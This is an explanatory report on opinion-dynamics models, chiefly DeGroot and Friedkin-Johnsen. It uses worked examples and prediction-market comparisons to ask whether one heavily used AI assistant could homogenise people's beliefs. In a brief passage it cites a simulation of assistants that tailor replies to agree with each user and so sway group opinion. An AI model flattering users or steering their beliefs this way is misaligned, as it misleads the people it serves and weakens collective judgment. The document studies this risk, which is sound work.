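# Opinion-dynamics models and the risk that one widely used AI assistant makes people's beliefs alike

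## The question and the terms used to answer it

Opinion dynamics is the mathematical study of how people's views change as they hear the views of others. A model needs a number for each person's opinion, a record of who listens to whom, and a rule that turns this round's opinions into the next round's. Shirzadi, Cruciani and Zehmakan (2025), in *Opinion Dynamics*, review more than a dozen such models and note that computer scientists, physicists, sociologists and economists have often developed them in parallel, each group with its own vocabulary. Some models treat an opinion as a choice between two options, but those most relevant here treat it as a point on a scale, such as the probability a person gives to some event. Researchers most often study how long opinions take to settle and whether people end up in agreement or in separate camps.

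Older opinion-dynamics models describe people who influence one another. Researchers have recently begun to add an AI assistant that a large part of the population consults. Do these models predict that people's beliefs become alike when one assistant advises very many of them on the same matters and they give its answers a lot of weight?

AI assistants already have enough users to make the question worth asking. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to its *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). Google announced in August that more than 1 billion people use its Gemini app each month (*More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month*, 2026), and Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported in October that 350 million of them had arrived within a year. The two companies' figures can't be added to get a total number of people,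 because one is weekly and the other monthly, and many people presumably use both products.

The number of users is also a poor measure of how much those users defer to the assistant. Google mentions more than 150 million generated images a day, homework requests with files attached, and an assistant that books rides through other apps on the phone. Asking for a poster, for example, does not involve taking advice. The models require a value for reliance (β), the share of the social influence on a person that comes from the assistant, which usage figures do not measure. If reliance were near zero, even a billion users would pose no threat to the variety of their beliefs.

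The form of the contact matters as well as its size. Each user talks to the assistant through a private channel, meaning that other users cannot see the conversation. Newspaper readers know roughly what their neighbours read because they all get the same front page, but a person who asks an assistant whether a vaccine is safe or a war is likely does not know what answers other people got.

### Influence networks

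An influence network is a set of nodes together with the weight each node gives to the others' opinions and to its own. A node may be a person or some other source, such as a newspaper or an assistant. Each node's weights sum to 1, so they work as shares of attention. Here is a network of three people, to be read along the rows:

| | Weight on Ana | Weight on Ben | Weight on Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
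| **Ana** | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| **Ben** | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| **Cara** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Suppose the three disagree about whether a new railway line will open on time. Ana puts the chance at 20%, Ben at 50% and Cara at 80%. In each round, without learning anything new about the railway, everyone replaces their opinion with a weighted average of all three. Ana's new figure is 0.5 × 20 + 0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 80 = 47. Ben moves to 59 and Cara to 71. The gap between the highest and lowest opinions falls from 60 points to 24, and another round takes it below 10. With further rounds, all three approach 65%. A theorem about the DeGroot model gives the general conditions under which opinions converge in this way. The group's average started at 50 and ends 15 points closer to Cara's starting view because the other two gave her much more weight than they gave each other.

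Each column shows how much influence one person has. Cara's column holds the large numbers, and if the table had a million rows and most of them gave her weight, she would be a hub, meaning a node to which very many others give weight. If her own row were 0, 0 and 1, she would listen only to herself. She would then be a stubborn node, one that influences others and never changes its own opinion, and Ana's and Ben's opinions would converge to her 80%.

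An assistant with a billion users is a hub if those users give it weight. Whether it is also a stubborn node depends on the time span. Over a few weeks, the underlying system stays much the same whatever its users believe, so treating it as a stubborn node is a fair approximation. Over several years, the company trains new versions partly on text that users have written, so users may have some influence on the assistant.

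Treating an assistant as a single node is a questionable simplification, because a node has one opinion at a time and an assistant can give different answers to different people. *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), a simulation study of groups whose members use AI, compares neutral assistants with assistants that tailor their replies to a user's profile, either to agree or to disagree. The tailored assistants influenced the group's opinions more than the neutral ones did. A model with one hub and one opinion will misdescribe an assistant that agrees with everybody, because such an assistant acts like a separate friend to each user, one who shares that user's view.

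### Three outcomes that are easy to confuse

In this report, homogenisation means a fall in the spread of opinions across a population, whatever happens to the average. Belief collapse is the extreme case, in which the spread falls to zero or close to it. In the railway example, the first round was homogenisation, and the approach to a shared 65% is belief collapse. Neither term implies that 65% is a bad estimate.

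That is why it helps to keep the spread apart from two other things an assistant could change, the average belief and the accuracy of beliefs. Imagine four residents who each guess what percentage of their city's buses are electric:

| Case | Beliefs | True figure | Average belief | Gap, highest to lowest | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any advice | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 55 | 50 | 60 | 20 |
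| The average moves | 30, 50, 70, 90 | 55 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| The spread shrinks | 45, 48, 52, 55 | 55 | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Beliefs become less accurate | 20, 40, 60, 80 | 80 | 50 | 60 | 30 |

When the average moves, everyone shifts up by ten points. They disagree exactly as much as before. They are also no worse informed, because the group has gone from five points too low to five points too high. A company that wanted to sway an election would care about this shift and might not care about the spread. When the spread shrinks, the residents' beliefs move closer together, but the average stays the same. In the last row, the beliefs stay the same, but the city has bought more electric buses. An assistant whose information predates the purchase gives nobody a reason to revise their belief, so the population becomes less accurate even though its average and spread haven't changed.

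The outcomes can occur together. If the assistant kept answering 20 and all four residents adopted that figure while the true figure was still 55, the average would move by 30 points, the spread would fall to zero and the average error would rise to 35. This is only one possible case, but it is the one people usually have in mind when they worry about a single source of advice.

For a question with one fixed answer there is an exact relation between the three. The average squared error of the individuals equals the squared error of their average belief plus the variance, which is the usual measure of spread:

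average squared error = (average belief − truth)² + variance

Before any advice, the residents' figures give 5² + 500 = 525. After the spread shrinks, they give 5² + 14.5 = 39.5. Homogenisation around an unchanged average therefore always makes individuals more accurate by this measure, which is awkward for anyone who treats a loss of diversity as harm by definition.

The harm, if there is any, is to the group, whose average is no better than before and whose members may now make future mistakes in the same direction. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, note that the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of a crowd's average to beat most of its members, depends on independence, diversity and the absence of dominant participants. If four people make separate errors, those errors can cancel out in the average, but this can't happen if all four took the same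 figure from the same assistant.

People can also come to agree well before they are right. *Extending the Hegselmann-Krause Model of Opinion Dynamics to include AI Oracles* (2025) starts from a model in which people average only the opinions close to their own, then adds a signal of the truth and an AI "Oracle" with its own opinion. When everyone had access to the truth signal, opinions eventually reached the truth, however little weight people gave the signal. In some runs, though, opinions first converged rapidly on the Oracle's value and only then moved slowly towards the truth, so for a time people agreed almost completely and were still wrong. The time to reach the truth fell steeply as people gave the truth signal more weight.

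Whether beliefs have become more alike also depends on whose spread is measured. In *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics*, neutral assistants had more influence in like-minded groups than in mixed ones, since even a neutral answer brings a like-minded group something it was not hearing. One such group might have beliefs of 19, 20 and 21, and another 79, 80 and 81. If one member of each consults an assistant and moves 15 points towards the middle, the groups become 19, 20 and 36, and 64, 80 and 81. The gap between the lowest and highest beliefs in each group has widened from 2 points to 17, but the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) across all six people has fallen from 30 to about 26. Members of both groups would report more disagreement around them, even though the population has homogenised by the definition above.

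### Why an influential trader is the natural comparison

Long before AI assistants, economists had documented well how one participant, a large trader in a prediction market, can have an outsized effect on what others think is likely. A prediction market is an exchange for bets on future events. *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), a proposed rule from the US derivatives regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), uses the formal name event contracts for these bets. The simplest kind, which Wolfers and Zitzewitz call winner-takes-all in *Prediction Markets* (2004), pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. A price of 60 cents can be read as a probability of about 60%, as long as traders don't much mind the risk at the stakes involved.

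On many exchanges, a trade pairs two people with opposing views of that price. On others, traders deal with an automated market maker, a program that sells shares on either outcome from its own reserves and sets the price by a formula. Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) prove in *How manipulable are prediction markets?* that in a market run by such a program, anyone whose own probability is above the price will buy "yes" shares, anyone whose probability is below it will buy "no" shares, and anyone whose probability equals it will hold neither. If a "yes" share costs 60 cents, a trader who puts the chance at 70% expects to gain 10 cents on each one. A sceptic who puts the chance at 45% can pay 40 cents for a "no" share that the sceptic values at 55 cents.

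Everyone can watch the market price change. Wolfers and Zitzewitz describe a 2003 contract on whether the US defence official John Poindexter would lose his post by the end of August. In early trading, the price implied a 40% chance. It rose to around 80 within minutes of the first reports that insiders expected him to resign, fell back towards 50 as the month went on without a fixed date, and closed at 96 on the day his resignation letter came out.

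A trader with enough money, usually called a "whale", can move a prediction market's price without any news. Smart and colleagues give the example of a French national who bet $45 million on Donald Trump on Polymarket in 2024 and temporarily pushed up Trump's odds. Some of the other traders in their model herd, meaning that they shift their own estimates towards the market price, so a whale who moves the price influences all of them at once. This makes the whale a hub in an influence network, and a stubborn one if the whale will not reconsider. A widely used assistant resembles such a hub because it also reaches many people at once.

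The comparison between a widely used assistant and a whale, a trader large enough to move a market's price, has limits that affect nearly all the conclusions drawn from it. Traders who think a whale has distorted the price can profit by betting the other way, which tends to pull the price back. An assistant's users don't bet against one another and earn nothing by correcting one another's beliefs. Traders can also all see the price, but users can't see what the assistant tells other users.

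A third difference is that a large trader may move a market's price without changing most traders' private beliefs. Wolfers and Zitzewitz warn that the market's median expectation can differ from the median expectation of the people in it. A price of 60 cents, for example, is compatible with one group of traders who put the event's probability at 20% and another who put it at 90%. An assistant doesn't act through a price, so any effect it has is directly on its users' beliefs.

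### What each kind of evidence can establish

Some of the evidence on homogenisation consists of proofs. Given an influence network and an updating rule, mathematicians can work out exactly where opinions must end up from any starting point. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) does this for a network in which AI alters posts, or adds context to them, before other people read them. The simplest version of the model gives an explicit formula for the final opinions. Such a proof establishes with certainty what follows if people average opinions in the assumed way with the assumed weights, but it cannot show that people actually do this.

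Simulations can handle cases too complex to solve with a formula, such as groups of varied people who consult assistants that behave differently. Simulation results depend on what the programmer built in, so *GenAI as an 'Invisible Hand' in Opinion Dynamics* presents its findings, including the one about like-minded groups, as hypotheses for others to test.

The models assume values for the weights, which experiments with people can estimate. A researcher gives advice to randomly chosen participants and measures how far their opinions move compared with those of the other participants. Because the choice is random, the difference can reasonably be attributed to the advice. But most experiments are short, the researcher picks the questions, and participants may not treat an unfamiliar assistant in a study the way they treat the one on their own phone. A single session also doesn't show whether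 people return to their old opinion a month later, which in some of the models determines whether belief collapse occurs.

Data from everyday use of assistants have the realism that experiments lack, but people choose whether and how to use an assistant, so heavy users may have differed from everyone else beforehand. Much of this data also concerns what people write, and two people can write similar paragraphs while believing different things. Markets are easier to study because their prices are public. Rasooly and Rozzi could therefore place bets at random across hundreds of markets and record every price hourly for a month. Nobody outside the companies can collect a billion private conversations this way, and even the companies' logs record what users typed, not what they went on to believe.

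## The DeGroot model with one heavily weighted source

The railway example, in which Ana, Ben and Cara repeatedly averaged one another's estimates, is a small case of the DeGroot model. If x(t) is the list of everyone's opinions at round t and W is the table of weights, the whole model fits on one line:

x(t+1) = W x(t)

Multiplying by W computes everyone's average at once. The rule assumes that people learn nothing new about the world between rounds and never change how much weight they give to anyone.

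The social psychologist John French published an early version of the model in 1956, and the mathematician Frank Harary developed it in 1959. The model is named after the statistician Morris DeGroot, who used it in 1974 to describe how committee members might settle on a shared probability. According to Mossel and Tamuz's survey for mathematicians, *Opinion Exchange Dynamics* (2014), DeGroot's contribution was to apply standard results about Markov chains to a society. A Markov chain is a random process whose next step depends only on where it is now.

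### When averaging ends in agreement

Opinions in the model converge to a single shared value, whatever they were at the start, if the network meets two conditions. It must be strongly connected, meaning that each person pays attention to every other, directly or through other people. It must also be aperiodic, which prevents opinions from cycling forever. *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) gives the simplest example of a network that fails the second condition, in which two people each ignore their own opinion and adopt the other's. If they start at 20% and 80%, they swap figures every round and never converge.

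A network is aperiodic if the lengths of its closed loops have no common divisor greater than 1. A strongly connected network is aperiodic if at least one person gives some weight to their own current opinion, because this creates a loop of length 1. Aperiodicity is therefore a very weak requirement for a model of people.

Agreement follows whether or not there is a hub. At least one of the people with the lowest opinion must be listening to somebody with a higher one, since otherwise no chain of attention would lead out of the lowest group. The listener's opinion therefore rises. For the same reason, the opinion of at least one person in the highest group falls. An average can't fall outside the range of the numbers that go into it, so the range of opinions never widens, and over enough rounds it shrinks to nothing.

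### Long-run influence

The shared value is a weighted average of the starting opinions, and each node's weight in that average is its long-run influence. In the railway example, Ana and Ben have a long-run influence of 1/6 each and Cara has 2/3, which gives the 65% that all three approach. Cara's long-run influence is well above the direct weight of 0.4 that Ana and Ben each gave her in every round.

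To find these numbers for any network, call the row of long-run influences s. Starting from opinions x(0), the group is heading for the consensus s x(0). One round later its opinions are W x(0), and it is still heading for the same consensus, so s x(0) = s W x(0). This holds whatever the starting opinions were, which is only possible if

s = s W

A node's influence is therefore the sum of the influences of everyone who listens to it, each multiplied by the weight that listener gives it. Cara gets 1/6 × 0.4 from Ana, the same from Ben, and 2/3 × 0.8 from herself, which adds up to 2/3.

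Mathematicians call s the stationary distribution of W. Suppose we trace Ana's current opinion back by picking one of the people she listened to in the last round, with probabilities equal to her weights, then one of the people that person listened to in the round before, and so on. After many steps, the chance that we are at a particular node settles at that node's entry in s, whoever we started from. Mossel and Tamuz point out that this quantity is called PageRank when the nodes are web pages.

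### An assistant with 5% of the weight

Now let the network consist of an assistant and any number of users. Each user gives the assistant a weight of β (reliance) and divides the remaining 1 − β equally among all the users, themselves included. The assistant gives a total weight of γ (the learning weight) to its users and keeps 1 − γ on its own opinion. If s is now the assistant's long-run influence alone, the users together have 1 − s, and the rule above becomes

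s = β(1 − s) + (1 − γ)s, so s = β / (β + γ)

For given values of β and γ, the assistant's long-run influence is the same whether it has a thousand users or a billion. It also doesn't depend on how users listen to one another, provided that each of them gives the assistant weight β. Golub and Jackson reach an equivalent formula for a network they call an unbalanced star, in which followers listen only to themselves and to the centre.

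Suppose the users start with scattered opinions that average 40%, and the assistant starts at 70%:

| Reliance (β) | Learning weight (γ) | Assistant's long-run influence | Rounds for the gap between assistant and users to halve | Final shared opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | – | – | – | 40% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.6 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 13.2 | 69.4% |
| 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 13.5 | 70% |

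In each round, the users' average moves towards the assistant by a share β of the gap, and the assistant moves towards the users by a share γ, so the gap is multiplied by 1 − β − γ. If β is 0.05 and γ is 0.001, this factor is 0.949 and the gap halves in about 13 rounds, when the users' average is about 54%. After 50 rounds, the users' average is 67% and the assistant has moved by less than one percentage point.

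The assistant's long-run influence depends only on the ratio of β to γ, so low reliance protects users less than one might expect. If both weights were a hundred times smaller, that influence would still be 0.98, although the gap would take about 1,360 rounds to halve instead of 13. The model doesn't specify how long a round is. If people revisit a question once a week, 13 rounds take about three months and 1,360 take 26 years, by which time most questions have been answered or forgotten. The long-run result may therefore have little practical relevance when reliance is low, even if it is true.

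Long-run influence also depends on which users the assistant learns from. Golub (2026) notes in *Spectral Methods in Microeconomics* that a single link from a highly influential node can be enough to make another node influential. In the second row of the table, the assistant's influence is 0.5. If it gives its whole learning weight of 0.05 to one user instead of spreading it, that user ends up with about 2.5% of the long-run influence in a population of a billion, even if no other user gives them extra weight.

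### How 5% of the weight becomes 98% of the influence

*Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions* (DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel, 2003) attributes this kind of result to persuasion bias, a form of double counting in which people fail to allow for repetition in what they hear. As a result, in the paper's model, a person's influence depends on how well connected they are as well as on how accurate they are.

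In the worked example, every user is at 41.5% after one round (0.95 × 40 + 0.05 × 70) and has heard every opinion. If 5% was the right weight for the assistant, 41.5% is the right conclusion and the users should stop there. Golub and Jackson explain that a careful statistician would combine independent reports with normally distributed errors by averaging them once, weighting each source by its precision. Users go wrong when they keep averaging with the same weights. In the second round, they hear 70% from the assistant again, both directly and through one another's opinions, which already reflect it. With γ at 0.001 they end at 69.4%, so about 28 of the 29 points they move come from counting the same answer repeatedly.

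Someone who asks an assistant the same question every week and gets the same answer will probably notice the repetition and, unlike an agent in the model, may not move any further toward that answer. The repetition is harder to notice when a colleague passes on the answer without mentioning where it came from.

The starting average of 40% also assumes that users have opinions before they consult the assistant, but on many questions people have none. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) extends the DeGroot model to populations in which some people start with no opinion. The final weight of each initial opinion then depends, roughly, on how many people are closer in the network to its holder than to anyone else who started with an opinion, and on how well connected those people are. Networks that would have pooled everyone's information in the ordinary model may use only a fraction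 of it. An assistant is one step away from all its users. If a thousand people in a million have a view about a new food additive and the rest ask the assistant first, most of the "users' opinions" in the first round of averaging will have come from the assistant.

### When a large crowd finds the truth

Golub and Jackson asked when people who average in this naive way arrive at the truth. In their model, each person starts with the true answer to a question plus an independent error that is zero on average. In a large population, the plain average of all the starting opinions would therefore be almost exactly right. They call a society "wise" if its members' final opinions get arbitrarily close to the truth as the population grows, and prove that this happens if and only if the most influential member's long-run influence shrinks to zero.

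The error in the consensus is the weighted sum of everyone's initial errors, with the long-run influences as weights. The errors cancel out when all the influences are tiny, but if one node keeps an influence of 0.5, half of that node's error remains in the consensus however many people join. If the assistant's error is typically as large as one user's, the consensus of a billion users and an assistant with an influence of 0.5 is about as accurate as the average of four independent people's guesses, and with an influence of 0.98 it is about as accurate as one person's guess.

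An assistant could only partly avoid this by learning more from its users. Golub and Jackson also prove that a society can't be wise if some small group receives at least a fixed minimum of attention, direct or indirect, from everyone else. Their proof shows that a node to which everyone else gives a weight of at least β has a long-run influence of at least β/(1 + β), or about 4.8% for β = 0.05. The worked example reaches this minimum when γ is 1, where the assistant replaces its opinion with the users' average every round. Even then, 4.8% of the final consensus comes from the assistant's first answer, because that answer has already affected every user.

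The theorem compares the assistant with a crowd whose errors are independent and cancel out perfectly, which is a very high standard. Suppose instead that most people overestimate the crime rate by about ten points because they watch the same news. Adding more of them doesn't remove the error, and an assistant that is off by two points would make the consensus more accurate. Golub and Jackson allow for something like this when they warn against paying too much attention to small groups of pundits "unless those individuals have information that dominates that of the rest of society." How much a hub reduces the crowd's accuracy depends on how independent people's errors were before it arrived, which the model takes as given.

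Fast agreement isn't a sign of error either. A society whose members all weight one another equally agrees after one round and is wise, though it would agree just as quickly if everyone listened to one person, and would then be only as accurate as that person.

### Agreement with and without the hub

In every row of the worked example's table, including the one with no assistant, the users all hold the same opinion after the first round because they average with one another. The assistant changes the opinion they finally settle on, from 40% to as much as 70%, and adds a long period in which they move towards it together. If the users mixed less thoroughly, agreement would take longer, but the consensus theorem guarantees that any strongly connected and aperiodic population reaches consensus even without a hub.

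A hub can determine whether people agree only if it links groups that had no connection before. Golub and Jackson cover this case in an appendix. A group is closed if its members listen only to one another, and each closed group reaches its own consensus, which may differ from the others'. For example, if two towns of equal size ignore each other and have average opinions of 20% and 80%, each town comes to agree internally, but the 60-point gap between them never closes. If everyone in both towns then gives the same assistant a weight of 0.05, the gap shrinks by 5% a round, to 6 points after 45 rounds.

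Complete separation is rare, so suppose the towns listen to each other, but only with a weight of 0.001. The theorem now applies, so they will eventually agree with or without the assistant. The gap between them takes about 350 rounds to halve without the assistant and 13 with it. If a round is a week, after a year the towns would be 54 points apart without the assistant and about 4 points apart with it. For practical purposes, the assistant would have made people's beliefs alike, even though they would eventually have agreed without it.

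This result gives more reason to worry about homogenisation than any other in the DeGroot model. It requires a society of groups that mostly talk among themselves, which is plausible. Golub and Jackson survey several lines of work showing that insular societies converge more slowly than cohesive ones, and they single out homophily, people's tendency to associate with others like themselves, as a cause of slow convergence. The speed depends on the second-largest eigenvalue of W, because each round multiplies the most persistent disagreement by that number. For the two towns without the assistant, it is 0.998.

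Giving popular sources more weight doesn't always speed up agreement. *Degree-Weighted DeGroot Learning* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2023) models people who give extra weight to contacts who themselves have many contacts. This extra weight made societies less wise. It could speed up agreement when poorly connected groups outnumbered well-connected ones, but it slowed agreement when well-connected groups were more numerous. One assistant advising many small communities resembles the first situation, so the faster agreement in the two towns is expected. Several popular sources that disagree with one another could slow agreement instead.

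### Many issues, one dimension

DeMarzo and colleagues showed that, in the DeGroot model, as people with persuasion bias communicate, their opinions on many different issues come to lie along a single "left-right" spectrum. In the example of the two towns, a resident's view of the railway may at first be unrelated to their view of a vaccine or a tax. After a few rounds, the residents of each town nearly agree with one another on every subject, and the remaining disagreement is between the towns. Anyone who knows where a resident stands on the railway can then work out where that resident stands on the vaccine.

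Musco, Ugander and colleagues (2021), in *How to Quantify Polarization in Models of Opinion Dynamics*, give a simpler proof for networks in which attention is mutual. Under mild conditions, the pattern of the remaining differences approaches a list of positions, one for each person, called the second eigenvector of the weight table. The pattern depends on who listens to whom, and people's original opinions can at most swap its left and right. The prediction has some experimental support, since Louis, Troumpounis and Tsakas (2023) confirmed it in *Communication and the emergence of a unidimensional world* for people who kept trusting the same neighbours on a fixed network.

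The population's opinions on each issue therefore become more alike, while its views on different issues become more tightly linked. An observer who noticed only the second change might well report that society was splitting into two camps.

### Whether collapse is a prediction or an assumption

When γ is 0, the assistant is a stubborn node, and any positive reliance on it ends in full belief collapse. Let D be the initial distance between the assistant's opinion and that of the user furthest from it. In the next round, every user gives weight β to the assistant and the rest to people at most D away from it, so nobody can be further from it than (1 − β)D. After t rounds this bound is (1 − β)ᵗD, which goes to zero for every β above zero. With β at 0.001, the bound takes about 690 rounds to halve. People who never use the assistant also converge to its opinion if they listen to someone who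 does and no other stubborn source reaches them.

Mossel and Tamuz call a stubborn node a "cheater". Several cheaters with different opinions prevent full consensus, though they may not preserve much variety. Suppose half the users give a weight of 0.05 to an assistant that always answers 30%, the other half give the same weight to a rival that always answers 70%, and everyone spreads the remaining 0.95 evenly across all users. The two halves settle at 49% and 51%. Competition between assistants keeps opinions far apart only if their users also stop listening to one another.

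The result for a single stubborn hub holds for every hub, every starting opinion and every positive β, so it depends more on the model's updating rule than on anything about assistants. It is therefore not a reliable forecast of what a popular assistant will do to public opinion. Musco and colleagues make the same criticism of the DeGroot model without a hub, which always drives the variance of opinion to zero, whereas many people believe that polarisation has been growing.

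They keep the model but change the measure, using, for example, the share of a person's contacts who are on the same side of the average as that person. In their simulations, including those on Facebook networks from New York University and Stanford, this share rose over time even as the standard deviation of opinions fell. This may be a good explanation of why people feel surrounded by agreement and cut off from the other side. It doesn't help with homogenisation, because the spread of opinions still collapses.

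So a simulation in which DeGroot users converge after someone adds an assistant is not evidence that the assistant made them converge. It is more useful to compare the same population with and without the assistant, because the model predicts where opinions settle and how long they take. Even these predictions assume that the weights never change, which is why Golub and Jackson describe the model as rigid. A user who caught the assistant in several mistakes would presumably give it less weight, and β would fall. Mossel and Tamuz think that models of this kind can serve at most as allegories.

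The model also has no term for attachment (λ), the weight a person keeps on their original opinion. People in a DeGroot network can give themselves as much weight as they like, but that weight goes to their opinion from the previous round, not their original one. Someone who gives themselves 99% and an assistant whose opinion never changes 1% therefore moves slightly toward the assistant each round and eventually ends up with its opinion.

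## The Friedkin-Johnsen model, in which people keep part of their own view

In 1990, the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen published an extension of the DeGroot model that includes attachment. In every round, each person goes back to the opinion they started with and mixes it with what they hear from others:

x_i(t+1) = λ s_i + (1 − λ) × (weighted average of the neighbours' opinions at round t)

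Here s_i is person i's original opinion, λ is their attachment to it, and the neighbours are all the nodes to which they give weight. If λ is 1 for everyone, nobody changes their mind, and if it is 0 for everyone, the rule becomes the DeGroot model, in which a single stubborn source draws everyone to its opinion. *Opinion Dynamics with Random Actions and a Stubborn Agent* (Abrahamsson, Danev and Larsson, 2019) proved this result under weaker assumptions than earlier work.

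Attachment changes the outcome of the railway example. If Ana, Ben and Cara keep the same weights for one another but each has a λ of 0.3, they no longer all approach 65%. They settle at about 46%, 59% and 71%, so the highest and lowest views stay about 25 points apart.

### Why disagreement survives

To find where opinions settle in any network, put each person's λ on the diagonal of a table Λ that has zeros everywhere else, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves any list of opinions as it was. Once opinions have settled, another round changes nothing, so x* = Λs + (I − Λ)W x*. Solving for x* gives

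x* = (I − (I − Λ)W)⁻¹ Λ s

According to *Not Everyone Has a Voice, or an Ear, on Social Media* (Theologis, Gionis and colleagues, 2026), opinions in a strongly connected, aperiodic network always reach this equilibrium if at least one person has a λ above zero.

When everyone has the same λ, the formula expands into a sum that is easier to interpret:

x* = λs + λ(1 − λ)Ws + λ(1 − λ)²W²s + …

With λ at 0.3, a person's final opinion is 30% their own original opinion, 21% their neighbours' original opinions, about 15% those of their neighbours' neighbours, and so on in shrinking amounts. In the DeGroot model, we could trace an opinion back from person to person for so long that the starting point no longer mattered. Here, the trace has a 30% chance of stopping at each person, including the first. It takes 2.3 steps on average, so it usually ends close to where it started, and people in different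 parts of the network end up with different mixtures of original opinions.

The two models are also linked by a simple formula. If one round of DeGroot averaging would leave a share μ of some difference between people, then with attachment the share of that difference that survives for good is

λ / (1 − (1 − λ)μ)

In the railway network, one round of averaging shrinks every gap to 0.4 of its size. With λ at 0.3, the formula gives 0.3/0.72, or about 0.42, so a gap of 60 points shrinks to 25 and stays there.

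Whether x or s better measures what someone believes is debatable. Ristache, Spaeh and Tsourakakis (2025), in *Countering Election Sway*, describe s as an innate opinion that people keep private and x as the opinion they express. On this reading, a fall in the spread of x might mean only that people have started to say similar things. The model can't show people's values of s becoming alike, because it assumes that these are fixed.

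Some evidence supports the rule itself. Ristache and colleagues cite a judgement by Friedkin and a co-author that no other model of this kind has been tested in a sustained series of experiments with human subjects. The experimental work they cite dates from 2011 and 2016, before today's assistants existed, so it supports the general form of the rule but not any particular value of λ for a person consulting an AI assistant.

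### Two towns and one assistant

Now add an assistant that always gives the same answer, a, and takes a share β of the social influence on each person:

x_i(t+1) = λ s_i + (1 − λ) × [β a + (1 − β) × (weighted average of peers' opinions)]

This example again uses two towns that ignore each other and have average opinions of 20% and 80%. Within each town, everyone listens equally to everyone. The assistant answers 50%, λ is 0.3 and β is 0.1, so each resident gives a weight of 0.30 to their own original opinion, 0.07 to the assistant and 0.63 to the rest of the town. The results below, including those for variations on this example, were calculated from the rule for this report and are not published findings.

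Call a town's original average s̄ and its final average m. Averaging the rule over all the residents gives m = λs̄ + (1 − λ)[βa + (1 − β)m], and therefore

m − a = (s̄ − a) × λ / (λ + (1 − λ)β)

The fraction is 0.30/0.37, or about 0.81. The towns settle at 25.7% and 74.3%, and the gap between them falls from 60 points to just under 49. Without the assistant, the gap would have stayed at 60.

The fraction depends only on the weight residents give their own original opinions (0.30) and the weight they give the assistant (0.07), not on the weight they give one another. Peers pass on both influences in the same proportions, so more conversation within a town doesn't protect it from the assistant or expose it further.

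Within a town, however, the assistant doesn't change how far apart people's opinions end up. Two neighbours hear the same town average and the same answer from the assistant, so their final opinions differ only in the term λs_i. If they started 20 points apart, they end 6 points apart with or without the assistant, because the town average already influenced everyone equally and the assistant only replaces part of that influence.

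Across the whole population, this is homogenisation but far from belief collapse. If the standard deviation within each town starts at 10 points, the standard deviation across both towns starts at about 32. It falls to 30 when the residents talk only among themselves, and to 25 when they also use the assistant.

The table shows how the result depends on attachment and reliance. Without the assistant, the gap between the towns would be 60 points in every row.

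| Attachment (λ) | Final gap, β = 0.1 | Final gap, β = 0.3 | Final gap, β = 0.5 | Share of differences within a town that survives, at any β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 points | 2 points | 1 point | 1% |
| 0.1 | 32 points | 16 points | 11 points | 10% |
| 0.3 | 49 points | 35 points | 28 points | 30% |
| 0.6 | 56 points | 50 points | 45 points | 60% |

The top row is close to the DeGroot result, with even modest reliance on the assistant nearly eliminating the difference between the towns. In the bottom row, people who take half of their social influence from the assistant still keep three-quarters of that difference. Attachment to one's own view therefore matters at least as much as reliance, and a study applying the model would need to measure both, not only how often people follow an assistant's advice.

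If the assistant answers 70% instead of 50%, the towns settle at 29.5% and 78.1%. The gap is still 49 points, but the population's average has risen from 50% to almost 54%, which could change the winner of a close election. Ristache and colleagues study an election that stands at 50.1% to 49.9%. They find on real network data that a small number of well-chosen stubborn nodes, which they call "stooges", can often move the median opinion far enough to change the result.

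Opinions also settle quickly. Each round multiplies a town's remaining distance from its final average by (1 − λ)(1 − β), which is 0.63 here, so nine-tenths of the movement happens in the first five rounds. In the DeGroot model, the assistant mainly sped up an agreement that towns with any contact would have reached anyway. When people keep part of their own view, towns that give each other a weight of only 0.001 and have no assistant stay 59.7 points apart permanently. The assistant therefore has a lasting effect, narrowing the gap to about 49 points, but this effect is smaller than the DeGroot model predicts.

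All of this assumes that people stay attached to the same original opinion forever. Someone who has held a view for a year may well have forgotten their earlier one. Suppose that each time residents' opinions settle, they come to regard the new opinions as their original ones, and the process starts again. Each round shrinks the gap between the towns to 0.81 of its previous size, leaving about 7 points after ten rounds. The Friedkin-Johnsen model therefore predicts either a moderate narrowing or a slow collapse of the gap, depending on how long people remember what they used to think.

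### Whose influence the assistant replaces

The assistant did not change the differences within the towns because all of its weight came from peers. Suppose instead that its weight of 0.07 comes from people's own original opinions, so that they give 0.23 to their own view, 0.07 to the assistant and still 0.70 to the town. Differences within a town then shrink to 23% of their original size, compared with 30% before, and the gap between the towns falls to 46 points. The first case describes a resident who asks the assistant instead of a neighbour, and the second describes one who asks it instead of thinking the question through.

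Ghaderi and Srikant (2012), in *Opinion Dynamics in Social Networks*, derive the Friedkin-Johnsen rule by assuming that people dislike both disagreeing with their contacts and departing from their original opinion. A person's penalty is the sum of the squared distances between their opinion and each contact's, plus K times the squared distance between their opinion and their original one. For a person with d contacts, the opinion that minimises this penalty is the Friedkin-Johnsen average, in which the original opinion has weight λ = K/(d + K). With seven contacts and a K of 3, λ is 0.3.

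If that person gains the assistant as an eighth contact and drops nobody, λ falls to 3/11, or about 0.27. The new contact reduces the weight on the person's own view and on their peers' views by the same proportion, so differences within a town also narrow a little. Any new contact, human or not, has this effect.

Differences within a town may also narrow because real communities don't mix fully. Theologis and colleagues point out that most people on social media read without posting, and they modify the model so that users post and read only some of the time. When a neighbour posts nothing in a round, the reader shifts that neighbour's weight to their own current opinion. Opinions never quite settle, but their expected values follow the ordinary rule with adjusted weights.

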